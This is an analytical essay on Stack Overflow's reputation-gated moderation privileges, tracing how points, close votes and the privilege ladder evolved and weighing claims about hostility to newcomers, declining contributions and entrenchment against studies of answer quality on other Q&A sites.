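# Reputation-gated privileges and insider control on question-and-answer sites

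## How these sites work and what is claimed about them

Stack Overflow is a public question-and-answer website for programmers. Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky founded it in 2008, and its software now also runs Stack Exchange, a network of sister sites on subjects from mathematics to cooking. Volunteers write the questions and answers and do most of the moderation. They correct the wording of posts, close unsuitable questions to new answers, and delete posts they judge worthless.

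How much of this work a volunteer may do depends on reputation, the points that a member gains or loses mainly through other members' votes on their posts. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) reprints the company's first list of frequently asked questions, which called reputation a "(very) rough measurement" of how much the community trusts someone. A privilege is an action that a member may take only after reaching a set reputation. The privilege ladder is the list of all privileges and the reputation each requires. Curators are members who use their privileges to edit, close, reopen or delete other people's posts, though most would probably call themselves users.

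### What happens to a question

A student learning the programming language C might not understand why her function fails to return an array she created inside it. She can ask as soon as she registers, because asking, answering and suggesting edits require no reputation, as Stack Exchange explains in its definition of the term. She writes a title and a body and adds tags, such as the name of the language, to help people who know the subject find her question.

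Other members then vote on it. The question's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the votes also change the student's reputation. For most of the site's history, members needed a little reputation to vote up and rather more to vote down. In late 2025 the company extended what Stack Overflow (2025) calls "free votes" to all users below those thresholds. These votes change a post's score but not its author's reputation.

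Readers can also comment under the question, though commenting on someone else's post has usually required a small amount of reputation. Comments are mainly for clarification, such as asking which compiler the asker is using or whether she can show the code. They earn no reputation.

Any registered member can answer a question unless it is protected, in which case only members who have already earned a few points on that site can answer. If an answer solves the student's problem, she can mark it as accepted. She chooses it based on what worked for her, so it may not be the answer that other members voted for most.

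Suppose her code is badly laid out. She can edit her own post at any time. A stranger with at least 2,000 points can edit it too, and the change appears at once. A stranger with fewer points can only suggest a change, which then waits in a queue. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports that members with enough reputation approve, reject or improve the suggestion, and that generally two approvals apply it to the post and two rejections discard it. An approved suggestion earns its writer some reputation, so a newcomer can begin earning reputation by editing, without having asked or answered anything.

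Most of the argument about the site concerns the next step, closing a question, which stops it from receiving new answers until somebody reopens it. A member with enough reputation (3,000 points, according to the list in *A Theory of Moderation*) can vote to close a question, and closing it normally takes votes from several such members. A guide on Stack Exchange's site for 3D printing says the usual grounds are that the question invites argument or extended debate, is too broad or too narrow, or belongs on another site.

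None of those grounds fits the student's question, but programmers have been asking it for decades, and somebody will probably recognise it. Curators may then close it as a duplicate, meaning they judge that the answers to an existing question already cover it. A notice on her page then directs readers to the older question.

A closed question stays visible on the site, the student and others can still edit it, and the members who can vote to close it can also vote to reopen it. Deletion is a separate step that hides a post from ordinary readers. Authors can sometimes delete their own posts, but otherwise only members with much higher reputation can vote to delete one. If the student thinks the curators were wrong, she can raise the matter on the meta site, a companion site where members and staff discuss how the main site is run.

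### Who the "moderators" are

Complaints about this system tend to be about "the moderators". Techzine, in *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?*, quotes a Reddit post in which Peter Huber describes "a small band of moderators who have dictatorship-like powers", which they got by collecting points. As Stack Overflow uses the term, nobody becomes a moderator that way, so Huber is describing curators.

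Others also use "moderator" loosely. *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto et al., 2026) says that "SO moderators" review suggested edits, a job that Shanto and colleagues elsewhere assign to community reviewers. The network's own wording is loose too, since guidance on one Stack Exchange meta site tells anyone with 15 points that they may contribute to moderating. The company tried to clear this up in *Our Theory of Moderation, Re-visited* (2018), which concedes that people who talk about "mods" often mean power users. Four groups need to be distinguished.

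Paid company staff write the software, so they decide what each privilege does and how much reputation it requires. Most have a "Staff" label on the meta sites. According to Stack Overflow's *Who are the staff, and what is their role here?*, a small subset also have a diamond beside their names because they need the moderation tools. Elected moderators have the same diamond, which is one reason outsiders confuse the two groups. A community department handles relations with the volunteers. Its head reports directly to the chief executive (Stack Overflow, 2025).

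Members of a site elect volunteer moderators, and the company appoints temporary ones on new sites. Stack Exchange's *Who are the site moderators, and what is their role here?* lists the powers they have that nobody else outside the company has. A single moderator's vote to close or delete something takes effect immediately, while curators need several votes. Moderators can also lock a post against all changes, suspend users for a set time and delete accounts. They must keep to a written agreement, and they hold the position for life unless they resign or, very rarely, lose it. The company calls them "human exception handlers", who in principle do as little as possible. They work through the posts that other members have flagged as spam, as offensive or as needing attention, and they settle disputes.

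The software grants curators each privilege when they have enough points, without an election or interview. In the early years, it sent no message when it did so. A member quoted in Stack Overflow's *Membership Has Its Privileges* (2010) had complained that people gained new powers without any explanation and then, usually with good intentions, did things that the site discouraged. The company responded by adding a congratulatory message and a link to a guide. Until then, it had mostly relied on newcomers to learn the norms from experienced users, so the people who held the powers also taught others how to use them.

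The last group, users without privileges, can ask and answer questions, edit their own posts and suggest edits to other people's. They cannot vote to close questions or to reopen them, even when curators have closed one of their own.

These groups overlap somewhat. Candidates for Stack Overflow moderator need 3,000 reputation points and certain badges, according to a guide on Meta Stack Exchange, so reputation also limits who can become a moderator. The distinctions still matter for interpreting complaints. If curators closed a question, the complaint bears on powers tied to reputation. Moderators issue suspensions, so a complaint about one bears on how the site elects and oversees them. Nearly anyone could have written a sneering comment, so a complaint about one doesn't necessarily concern either group's powers.

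### A library and a help desk

On his blog, Joel on Software, Spolsky begins his account of the founders' early conversations with comp.lang.c, a discussion group for C on Usenet, the network of forums that preceded the web. Every September, new undergraduates arrived and asked why they could not return a local array. The bored old-timers compiled lists of frequently asked questions and used them to tell people not to ask anything that anyone had asked before. In Spolsky's telling, the group languished because it catered only to the few people who had been there for a decade.

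He and Atwood therefore decided that no question would be too basic for Stack Overflow, as long as the asker had done some homework first. They were fine with experienced members getting bored with the repetition and leaving. Yet in the same essay, Spolsky says the site's main purpose is to build the world's greatest resource for software developers, and he compares it to the Library of Congress.

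The site has aimed both to help the person asking and to build a lasting library of answers for people who will arrive later, mostly from a search engine, and never ask anything. Much of the time one clear answer does both, because it helps the student who asked and the many students who read it afterwards.

They conflict when a question is a candidate for closing. A second copy of the array question harms the library because it splits the answers between two pages, and a later reader may land on the worse one. A vague question also harms it, because people can only guess at what would answer it, and the guesses stay on the page. Closing the duplicate sends everyone to the best existing answer, and closing the vague question prevents guesses until its author has clarified it.

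To the student, strangers have just stopped anyone from replying to her urgent problem, and she may not be expert enough to recognise that the older question is the same as hers. Spolsky grants that rules that seem sensible to insiders are "strange and maddening" to someone desperate to get some code to work.

Defenders of closing reply that she has misunderstood it. A contributor to Codidact, a similar network, argues that closing is meant to be temporary and is not a punishment, since it means only that a question is unsuitable now and could still become suitable. This describes the design correctly, but whether it matches the experience of the person asking depends on how often and how quickly closed questions reopen, and on whether that person understands that an edit might help. Huber complains that curators use duplicate closures to suppress discussion and that there is no easy way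 to challenge the decision. The design does not prevent this, because the people who can reverse a closure come from the same privileged group as the people who voted for it.

Stack Overflow has recently moved some way from its aim of building a library of answers. In February 2026 it opened the site to questions that ask for opinions and recommendations, which curators had historically closed. Stack Overflow (2026) contrasts these questions with the "single right answer" for which the site had been known. When it announced a redesign the same month, the company described its goal as "the space for every technical conversation" (Stack Overflow, 2026). But it still praises members who keep the "library of knowledge" up to date, and in a post of October 2026, reproduced by Slashdot, it stresses that the stored answers now help to train AI models.

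### Three claims

Critics draw three conclusions from this system, often in one breath.

The first claim is that gating powers by reputation produced hostility to newcomers. Angry testimony, however plentiful, would be evidence that newcomers met hostility, but not that gating contributed to it. Better evidence of gating's role would be that curators close or vote down newcomers' questions more often than equally good questions from established members, or that members treat newcomers more harshly after gaining privileges than before. A comparison with similar sites that don't gate powers by reputation would also help.

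The claim would be weaker if the hostility occurred mainly where reputation hardly matters. Spolsky thought that rudeness and condescension were a bigger obstacle to newcomers than the rules, and he located the unchecked snark in the comments, which require far less reputation than closing questions. His Usenet story also suggests that hostility doesn't depend on reputation, since comp.lang.c had bored, unwelcoming old-timers but no points. However, he is a founder defending a design, and the Usenet story is one anecdote. The claim would also be weaker if independent readers who did not know who had written the closed questions agreed that most of them were unanswerable as they stood.

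The second claim is that the system caused contributions to fall. Members asked more than 207,000 questions a month in early 2014 and only 808 in October 2026 up to the time of writing, as CNews reported in *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (2026). The fall is undisputed, but there are many possible causes and no agreement on which is responsible. The obvious one is AI systems that write and explain code. The Pragmatic Engineer, in *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, adds video tutorials and, from around 2020, programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking was more relaxed. A successful library of answers also needs fewer new questions, because more people find that theirs has already been asked.

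One test is when the decline began. If it began well before capable AI assistants existed, the site's own practices could help explain it, though so could Discord. Those practices would be a much less likely explanation if it began only with the assistants. A sharper test compares people whose first question curators closed with people whose similar questions stayed open. The claim would gain support if the first group later contributed less, and it would be weakened if both groups stopped contributing at the same rate or if comparable sites without reputation-gated privileges declined similarly.

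The causes may not be separable, however. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, asked in Techzine why anyone would put up with what they see as bad treatment once an alternative exists. On that view, hostility did little measurable damage until programmers had somewhere better to go, and then it did a great deal. If so, the recent loosening of reputation requirements is a poor test of their effect. If contributions don't recover, the alternatives could be the whole reason, even if the old requirements did real harm earlier.

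The third claim is that such systems entrench early members, letting them keep more power than their current contributions or numbers would give them. The suspected mechanism is cumulative advantage, in which people who are already ahead gain faster because they are ahead. This claim applies the most widely beyond programming, because it covers any scheme that gives people more say based on their record, including schemes for gathering public views on how AI systems should behave.

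Evidence that early members are entrenched would have to concern how much power they use or how hard it is for others to gain it. It could show, for example, that early members cast a larger share of the close and delete votes than their share of current answers, or that later arrivals must do much more good work to reach the same threshold. High scores among early members are not enough, because points above the last threshold bring almost nothing, and a member with 300,000 points casts the same single close vote as a member with 3,000. The claim fails for Stack Overflow if newer members climb at the same pace for the same effort, or if the early ones have mostly stopped using their privileges.

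## 2008–2010: Powers tied to points

Within two years of opening Stack Overflow, Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky settled most of the rules that people still argue about. The company has since changed how many points a vote on a question earns and how many votes it takes to close a question. For most of the site's history, though, the basic system stayed the same. Members earned points when other members voted for their answers, and those points gave them power over everybody's posts.

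### Earning points

Spolsky recalls in *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018) that the original idea for the points system was just to give members 10 points each time somebody voted up one of their answers. A downvote took 2 points from the author and, to discourage abuse, 1 point from the person casting it.

One upvote therefore made up for five downvotes. An answer with one upvote and four downvotes showed a score of −3, but its author still gained 2 points. Spolsky said the founders were less interested in punishing the author than in showing other people that the answer was wrong. As a side effect, almost anyone who kept posting gained points over time.

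Upvotes on questions also brought 10 points at first. In March 2010 the company cut this to 5 and recalculated every member's score as if the lower figure had always applied. The company explained in *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) that it thought answers had more "intrinsic value" than questions, and that askers already benefited by getting answers. Another reason was that a few members had posted hundreds or even thousands of questions and built up sizable scores from a trickle of votes. One blogger, who had complained that asking questions was the surest way to gain lots of points, welcomed the cut in *Reputation rule changes on StackOverflow* (2010) despite expecting to lose hundreds of points.

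In June 2011 the company went further and stopped deducting points from members for voting down questions, as announced in Stack Overflow's *Optimizing For Pearls, Not Sand* (2011). Since then, only downvotes on answers have taken a point from the voter. The company raised the points for question upvotes again in November 2019, as reported in Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019).

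Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the private version of its software, lists other ways to gain points under the current rules. The author of an accepted answer gets 15 points, and the asker gets 2 for accepting it. Each approved suggested edit earns 2 points, up to a total of 1,000. Members can also offer their own points as a bounty for a good answer. Anyone with 200 points on one site in the network starts with an extra 100 on every other, so an established member of the cooking site can comment and vote up posts on Stack Overflow without having written anything there.

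Members can gain at most 200 points a day from votes and suggested edits combined. The usual explanation is that the cap gives moderators time to catch automated accounts before they gain powers, and slows down people who are very active or merely lucky. The cap already existed in January 2009, when Jon Skeet, a Google programmer and the site's highest scorer, called reaching it every day "a fun little task" in *Stack Overflow reputation and being a micro-celebrity* (Skeet, 2009).

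At the time, whether points for an accepted answer counted towards the cap depended on when in the day they arrived. Skeet had worked out that having an answer accepted before he had reached 200 was of little use. The company fixed this in March 2010 by fully exempting accepted answers and bounties, as Stack Overflow's *The Great Reputation Recalc Begins* (2010) explains.

### The privilege ladder

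The table gives the main thresholds for established sites and for new sites in public beta, the trial stage in which anyone can join. The figures come from schas002's *Comparison of Stack Exchange privileges before and after graduation* (2016), where "graduation" means the end of that stage.

| Privilege | Established site | New site in public beta |
|---|---|---|
| Vote up; flag a post for attention | 15 | 15 |
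| Comment on anyone's post | 50 | 50 |
| Vote down | 125 | 125 |
| Review posts by new users | 500 | 350 |
| Edit anyone's post without approval | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Vote to close and reopen questions | 3,000 | 500 |
| Vote to delete closed questions; see moderation tools | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Protect questions from answers by newcomers | 15,000 | 3,500 |
| Vote to delete answers with negative scores | 20,000 | 4,000 |

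Some of these figures were set after the early years. Downvoting required only 100 points in March 2010. When Stack Overflow introduced congratulatory messages that October, it described 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 10,000 points as the important milestones. That list omits the higher thresholds, which may have been added later.

Members with 250 points can vote to close or reopen their own questions, which newly registered users cannot do. With that many points, the student whose array question was closed as a "duplicate" could cast one of the votes needed to reopen it, though other people would still have to agree.

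New sites need lower thresholds because nobody has had time to collect points. While a site is still private, one point is enough to vote up or down and to vote to close questions. Once the site opens to the public, voting to close takes 500 points, a sixth of the eventual requirement, and editing without approval takes half of its eventual requirement. Founding members therefore need far fewer points than later members to gain power over questions.

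However, early members can lose these powers when a site moves from one stage to the next, because the new thresholds apply to everyone at once. A member with 700 points who has been closing questions throughout the public beta loses that power on the day the requirement rises to 3,000. This is some evidence against the company having set out to entrench early members, since letting them keep their powers would have been easy.

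### How far away is a close vote?

A programmer who joined Stack Overflow in April 2010, just after the recalculation, needed 3,000 points to close questions. Everyone started with one point and earned 10 for each upvote on an answer, so she needed 300 upvotes. Because of the cap, only 20 upvotes could count per day, so reaching 3,000 points from votes alone would have taken at least 15 days.

She could go a little faster with accepted answers, which no longer counted towards the cap. Ten acceptances a day on top of the maximum from votes would have earned her 350 points a day, taking her past 3,000 on the ninth day.

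Hardly anybody climbs like that. A more ordinary member might average two upvotes per answer and have half of those answers accepted. Each answer would then earn an average of 27.5 points, so reaching 3,000 would take about 110 answers. That is a lot of work, though a keen volunteer might do it in a few months. The calculation doesn't account for how easily a later arrival could find 110 questions that others hadn't already answered well.

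Asking was a much slower route, because someone who only asked questions needed 600 upvotes, at 5 points each, to reach 3,000 points. The March 2010 change also applied to past votes, so a member who had earned 3,000 points entirely from votes on questions dropped to about 1,500 and lost the power to close questions and to edit other people's posts without approval.

### Why the founders tied powers to points

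The founders wanted points to keep knowledgeable people coming back. Jon Ericson, who worked with the volunteers as a community manager for the company, quotes an early podcast in *The Puppet Race* (Ericson, 2017) in which a listener asked Atwood how he planned to do this. Atwood answered that he had thought Xbox "achievements" were dumb until he started earning them and became obsessed. He believed they worked because other people could see them. Atwood was explaining the site's badges, but Ericson thinks the same reasoning applies to reputation.

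Spolsky traces Stack Overflow's reputation system to Reddit, a discussion site where a number called karma appeared beside each user's name but had no practical effect. Reddit's founders were inspired by Slashdot, an older technology news site where karma did have practical effects. Slashdot users whose posts drew many abuse reports could lose the right to post or moderate, but nobody was supposed to show off a high score. Stack Overflow combined the two systems by giving users a public score that they could be proud of and that also gave them powers.

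It is hard to know how much the points motivated people. Spolsky calls gamification "a very weak force" that can't get people to do things they have no interest in. Skeet said the competition partly fueled his addiction to the site, but he had answered questions on newsgroups for years without points and expected to carry on if the system broke.

Ericson wrote all or most of 11 examples for Stack Overflow Documentation, a collection of programming examples that the company was shutting down in 2017. In two months, only one of them got an upvote. He concluded that the project had failed to hook people because almost nobody voted. But he admits that the examples may not have been useful or that nobody may have seen them, so the lack of votes could have been a result of the failure rather than its cause.

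The founders also needed a way to share the work of running the site. In *A Theory of Moderation*, Stack Overflow describes dividing moderation into "thousands of teeny-tiny slices of effort" by ordinary users. A small company could hardly read every question, but it didn't want to leave the site unmoderated. Stack Overflow's *The Trouble With Popularity* (2012) describes Reddit's original hands-off approach as a bit shocking, and as one its author had never seen work anywhere.

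To share the work, the company had to decide which strangers to trust, and it already had a reputation score for each member. The original list of frequently asked questions said that members earned reputation "by convincing other Stack Overflow users that you know what you're talking about". That is a sensible way to recognise experts on a programming site, but it is less clear that it is a good way to choose people to judge questions. Spolsky's essay on the purpose of the points doesn't discuss the powers they bring on his own site.

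The founders could have kept rewards and powers apart, as other sites did. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (Liu and Miao, 2016) describes Yahoo Answers, a general question site where people got points for answering and even for logging in each day. With enough points, they could ask or answer more questions per day. On Wikipedia, editors have no official score and must ask the community for administrative powers such as deleting pages. Stack Overflow's curators automatically got power over what other people wrote once they had enough points.

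### How many people it takes to close a question

When Stack Overflow opened in 2008, a single member with 3,000 points could close any question. Atwood defended this that September in an email exchange with Mike Stone, a keen user. Stack Overflow's *I Move to Close This Question* includes parts of the exchange. Atwood saw closing as a way for experienced users to check ordinary votes, which might otherwise favour whatever was popular. He also pointed out that every online forum has locked threads.

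Stone replied that one person who didn't see how a question related to programming could close it, which he said he had seen happen repeatedly. Another member could reopen it, but the first could then close it again just as easily. He wanted several people to have to agree, to limit the damage one person could do and because he thought it would build the community.

Atwood came to agree that letting one person decide went against the spirit of a site where almost everything else went to a vote, and that it led to "ping-pong battles" between pairs of users. In *Stack Overflow: The Close Wars*, a user describes refreshing a page of jokes about Jon Skeet and finding that somebody had closed or reopened it nearly every time. On 31 December 2008 the company began requiring three votes to close a question and three to reopen it.

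In the same announcement, Atwood called closing "a step on the road to deletion". He thought some closed questions were worth keeping, particularly duplicates with different wording, because they help people who search in other terms find the answer. He thought most of the rest weren't particularly useful and would probably disappear eventually, and the company now let members with 10,000 points delete them. Atwood's early account put much more weight on removing questions than later defenders of closing do, who call it temporary.

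The company later raised the requirement from three votes to five. The date is uncertain, but a discussion on a sister site, *Why are some questions closed with less than 5 votes*, shows that five was the rule there by March 2013. Stack Overflow still required five in August 2019, when the company tried going back to three for thirty days.

The results were mixed. Risdal reports for the company in *Experiment results* that members nominated about as many questions for closing as before, but more of those nominations succeeded. The number of reopened questions rose by an even larger proportion. Questions closed at least twice rose from 100 to 188, which didn't worry her much because such fights were still rare. She was more concerned that questions closed without agreement on the reason had risen from 49 to 560. Their askers learned that several people objected but got no clear message about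 what to fix.

The trial had no comparison group, and it measured how efficiently members closed questions, not whether they closed the right ones. The company made the change permanent by about the start of 2020. A post on the site for system administrators, *Close/reopen vote threshold from 5 to 3*, cites the company's announcement that Stack Overflow was lowering the threshold "for good". Thirteen other sites in the network later planned their own trials.

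Throughout these changes, members needed 3,000 points to cast a close vote. The number of votes required determined how many of these members had to agree. When one vote was enough, each curator could close any question alone, which only moderators can do now. Requiring five votes meant that a single curator could do very little alone. Risdal notes that only a very small group took part in closing and reopening questions, so probably far fewer people made these decisions than were entitled to.

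### Answering as a qualification for judging questions

The 2010 rules made answering questions the main way to earn a vote on closing them. This had some merit, because people who answer many questions learn which they can answer and which they would have to guess at. They also have a stake in the site, because vague or repeated questions waste their time more than anyone else's.

But their interests differ from those of the person asking. An expert who has explained arrays forty times has good reason to want another question about them closed, even if the student who asked it still needs an answer. A member who mostly asks questions might sympathize more with the student, but under the 2010 rules that member needed twice as many upvotes to earn the same powers.

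The points also don't show which subjects a person knows. A person who earned 3,000 points by answering questions about databases can vote to close a question about statistical graphics. In *Make the Right / Positive Things Easier to Do than Wrong / Negative Things* (2018), a blogger proposes barring people from closing a question if they have never answered one under any of its tags. The blogger also suspects that some members follow earlier votes, and would hide those votes so that everyone has to decide independently.

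Restricting votes by subject might leave rare subjects with too few qualified people to close anything, and non-specialists can already recognise spam or a question with no code in it. The proposal makes more sense for duplicates, because a curator often needs to know the subject to tell whether the old answer solves the new problem.

Neither change would give curators feedback on how well they curated. People who write bad answers lose points, but the company's list of ways to lose points doesn't mention closing. A curator could vote to close ten questions, watch other members reopen all ten, and still have the same score and powers. Spolsky wanted people to lose points for downvoting so that they would mean their downvotes, but people lose no points for voting to close, which can affect the asker more.

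From March 2010, the company limited members who had cast more than 300 votes to two downvotes for every upvote. It expected this to affect about 6 people out of more than 100,000, but argued that mass downvoting did disproportionate damage and replaced friendliness with bitterness.

### Points that last

A member's score doesn't fall with time, and it often rises while the member is away because old answers keep attracting votes. In January 2009, Skeet had 2,420 answers on the site. He worked out that he would reach the cap if 1% of them got one upvote each in a day. He thought he could stop posting for a couple of days and still reach it.

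If points measure how much someone has helped, there is no reason for them to expire, because an answer from 2009 can still solve somebody's problem today. The case for keeping them is weaker if they measure whether someone should be closing questions, because the norms change. Stack Overflow's *Reputation and Historical Archives* (2012) recalls that polls and getting-to-know-you threads were reasonably normal in the early days, before the site became more focused and deleted them. Someone who left in 2009 with 3,000 points and returned ten years later would still have been able to vote to close questions, but their ideas about when to do so would have been rather outdated. Designers of other systems have tried letting points expire for similar reasons.

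Early members lost some of their gains through deletion. Under the 2010 rules, votes on deleted posts stopped counting once the company recalculated a member's score, and people who had joined early tended to have more deleted posts. The effect on their powers depended on how close their scores were to a threshold.

A reply to *Are privileges lost if reputations fall below threshold* confirms from the network's help pages that members who fall below a privilege's threshold lose that privilege. Even offering a bounty can cause this. A member with 3,050 points who offers 100 of them falls below the 3,000 needed to vote to close questions. The risk is tiny for members well above the threshold. At 2 points per downvote, a member with 10,000 points would need 3,501 downvotes, and no upvotes, to lose the close vote. A moderator can still suspend a member who behaves badly.

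### When trust becomes status

In *The meristocracy theory of community*, Ericson says the site starts out as a meritocracy, since members gain authority by showing ability. But once they have earned every privilege, he argues, other people's votes stop mattering and the site works "a lot more like an aristocracy", where authority comes from status. He calls the mixture a "meristocracy", in which people hold authority through a status they first earned by ability.

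This arose from a quarrel over a deleted question about why the makers of curl, a programming library, give it away for free. Ericson used his staff powers to restore it, and some experienced members were angry. He could see their point, because questions like that usually attract speculation from people who don't know the answer. But he also wondered whether they were angry mainly because he had interfered with their authority, though he says he doesn't know if that is true.

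The rules support the first part of his argument, and the change may come even earlier than he says. Members have full power to close questions at 3,000 points, so votes stop affecting that power before they have earned every privilege. Deletion is a partial exception, because members keep gaining extra delete votes for a while after 10,000 points.

His second step is more speculative. He suggests that experienced members have few other ways to show their commitment to quality, so treating newcomers harshly becomes a sign of status. But experienced members might equally be closing questions because the questions are bad. Ericson himself used to answer emails from people whom the site had banned from asking, and he was nearly always glad of the ban because their questions would have taken heroic effort to answer. If status were the cause, members should become quicker to close questions of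 the same quality as they gain standing, but Ericson offers no evidence that they do.

Ericson is more persuasive about how newcomers and long-standing members come to mistrust each other. Programmers who could ask good questions stay away because they expect abuse. Long-standing members then see mostly poor questions from newcomers, assume the next one will be poor too, and treat it accordingly. Nobody has to be malicious for this to continue, and Ericson later added a note saying he wasn't accusing members of being overly harsh. He blames the company for handing them "a toolbox with a variety of hammers" and then scolding them for using it on questions, and he suggests it could have given them something else to do, such as mentoring.

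## 2008–2014: Answer quality on open and reputation-gated sites

Curation might be worth some ill feeling between curators and newcomers if it gave everyone better answers. Curators could improve answers by rewriting muddled questions so that experts understand them, closing questions that nobody could answer, and deleting wrong answers. To find out whether this worked, researchers would have to compare Stack Overflow with sites where members had less power over each other's posts, or where everyone had that power.

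In Stack Overflow's early years, over 80% of questions got a good answer, according to the site's *State of the Stack 2010* (2011). Mamykina and colleagues reported in 2011 that members had answered more than 92% of questions, in a median time of 11 minutes.

Neither figure measures how many of the answers were correct, and curators can raise both without anyone writing a better answer. Suppose a site gets 100 questions and members answer 70 of them well. If curators then delete 15 of the questions that nobody answered, the share with a good answer rises from 70% to 82%. The deletions may save people some time, but readers still have the same 70 good answers.

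### Yahoo Answers, Google Answers and mailing lists

Yahoo Answers, which opened in 2005, was the largest of the open sites. Members could ask about almost anything, including matters of taste. According to Liu and Miao, new members started with 100 points, earned 5 for every answer, and got another 10 if theirs became the "best answer". The asker usually chose the best answer, and other members voted if the asker didn't. Slate reports 2 points rather than 5 for an ordinary answer, so Yahoo may have changed the rate.

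By Liu and Miao's figures, a member who posted 30 wrong answers earned 150 points, the same as a member who posted ten answers that became best answers. Slate complained that members got credit for answering whether or not they were right. As members earned points, they rose through seven levels, which raised their daily limits on questions and answers but gave them little power over what other people posted.

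Jinfo's *Google Answers is Dead! Long Live Google Answers!* (2007) reports that Google Answers started in 2002 and that askers paid between $2 and $200 for an answer. Edelman's *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers* (2004) describes it as a market that matched askers with people who already knew the answer or had the skills to find it. Readers could see askers' ratings of each answerer's earlier work and the number of refunds, so answerers had a public track record there too. Google closed the service in 2006.

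Mailing lists are older than either. Subscribers received questions by email, one at a time or in a daily bundle, and replied to the whole list. The lists had no agreed way to score reputation, although regular readers presumably learned whose advice to trust.

### Putting the same questions to several sites

The best-designed early comparison predates Stack Overflow. In *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites*, Harper, Raban and colleagues (2008) put 126 questions to several services, including Yahoo Answers, Google Answers and library reference desks. A panel then judged the replies.

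Google Answers usually gave the best answers, and paying more got better ones. Askers who paid $10 or more tended to get long, detailed replies with many links to sources, while those who paid $3 got answers no better than those on Yahoo Answers, which was free. Yahoo Answers also gave better answers than services that relied on particular individuals to reply, such as the libraries.

Because Harper and colleagues supplied the questions, no site could look good just because its members asked easier ones, an advantage the later comparisons lack. But they had no reputation-gated site to test, so their results bear on gating only indirectly. The results suggest that a site open to any answerer could get decent answers without a privilege ladder, matching cheap paid research and beating librarians, and that money could raise quality further.

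Shachaf (2010), in *Answer Reliability on Q&A Sites*, objects that this study is of limited use because it mostly covers services that have since closed. The closures make the study less useful for choosing where to ask a question today, but they matter much less for learning how different designs affect answers, since a closed site can still be evidence about its design.

### What people asked on Yahoo Answers

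Yahoo Answers is hard to compare with Stack Overflow because its members mostly wanted different things. In *Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers*, Adamic, Zhang and colleagues analysed a month of activity on the site. That month's activity included 1.2 million questions by 495,414 people, according to The University Record's *Yahoo Answers users seek advice, expertise*. Some categories worked much like technical forums, while people used others for advice or opinions.

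Even the technical questions were mostly easy. The researchers picked 100 programming questions at random and found only one that needed more than a year's programming experience. They considered the site's knowledge very broad but generally not very deep. A shortage of expert answers could therefore be because few questions needed an expert.

Their results also give a reason to distrust "best answer" as a measure of quality, because askers favoured longer answers. Adamic said this was true whether the question was about marriage, wrestling or science. In the technical categories, however, askers also more often chose answers from people who specialised in the subject.

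### Accuracy on four sites

Shachaf judged answers by whether they were correct, covered every part of the question, and gave a source the reader could check, rather than by which ones askers preferred. Her sample had 1,522 questions, with all their replies, from four sites: Yahoo Answers, Amazon's Askville, Answers Corporation's WikiAnswers, and the Wikipedia Reference Desk, where Wikipedia volunteers answer readers' questions.

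| Site | Questions answered | Accurate | Complete | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Reference Desk | 96% | 56% | 63% | 76% |
| WikiAnswers | 16% | 53% | 77% | 6% |
| Askville | 74% | 47% | 84% | 43% |
| Yahoo Answers | 85% | 32% | 75% | 25% |

Shachaf writes in her summary that Yahoo Answers, the most popular site, gave the least accurate, complete and verifiable information. Her figures support only the claim about accuracy. The Reference Desk gave the least complete answers, and WikiAnswers gave checkable sources least often.

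The accuracy result is also less certain than it looks. Shachaf reports a p-value of 0.07, so if the sites were equally accurate, differences at least this large would appear about 7 times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. Chance could easily account for the differences in completeness, but not for those in verifiability. The following year, Shachaf reported significant differences on all three measures in *A Comparative Assessment of Answer Quality on Four Question Answering Sites* (2011).

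The comparison has other limits. The Reference Desk sample had only 77 questions, all from April 2007, while the questions from the other sites date from the end of September 2008. Shachaf used questions people happened to ask on each site, so the questions differed between sites. If many people on Yahoo Answers asked for opinions, some of its low accuracy may come from questions that had no correct answer.

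Still, the Reference Desk's result is evidence against the idea that good answers depend on points. Wikipedia gives its editors no official score, and Liu and Miao note that anyone can edit most of its pages without registering. The other three sites displayed members' activity and rank on their profiles, and all scored lower on accuracy and verifiability. Shachaf suggests that the Reference Desk's volunteers thought of themselves as Wikipedians first, and so brought the encyclopedia's concern for accuracy and sources with them. They also developed their own policies, while Yahoo set the policies for its users.

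Whether gating improves answers may depend on whether the comparison is with a site that has little curation or one that lets nearly everyone curate. Ordinary members of Yahoo Answers had little power over each other's posts, whereas nearly everyone on Wikipedia can change what others write. Stack Overflow lies between the two. If its answers were better than Yahoo's, the reason might be that somebody was editing and deleting posts at all, which would support curation but not the requirement that curators first earn thousands of points. Supporting that requirement would take evidence that Stack Overflow's answers are better than those on a site where most people have the same powers from the start.

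Shachaf also examined how well people picked out good answers. On Yahoo Answers, 37% of the answers chosen as best were accurate, compared with 32% when she assessed all the replies to a question together, a difference that could be due to chance. The best answers were less complete (60% against 75%) and much less likely to give a source (9% against 25%), partly because a set of replies contains more information than any one of them.

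Choosing a best answer did little to improve accuracy on Yahoo Answers. Voting may well have worked better on Stack Overflow, where readers can often test an answer by running the code. If so, some of the success that people attribute to the voting system is due to the subject, programming, and the privilege ladder may have contributed nothing.

### R users on a mailing list and on Stack Exchange

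None of these studies included Stack Overflow. In *How Social Q&A Sites are Changing Knowledge Sharing in Open Source*, Vasilescu, Serebrenik and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with an open system by following the same people on both. They studied users of R, a programming language for statistics, who could ask for help on the r-help mailing list or on two Stack Exchange sites, Stack Overflow and the statistics site Cross Validated.

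The researchers collected about 97,000 discussions from r-help, going back to 1997, and about 28,000 questions about R from the two sites, up to March 2013. They matched people across the two sources by name and email address. Of the 16,569 people who had posted to r-help since Stack Overflow opened, 1,293 had also asked or answered a question about R on Stack Exchange.

From about 2010, people asked fewer and fewer questions on r-help, while the number of questions about R on Stack Exchange grew at an increasing rate. People who used both were unusually active on each. Among r-help members who both asked and answered questions, those who also used Stack Exchange had posted answers in a median of four r-help discussions, compared with one for the rest.

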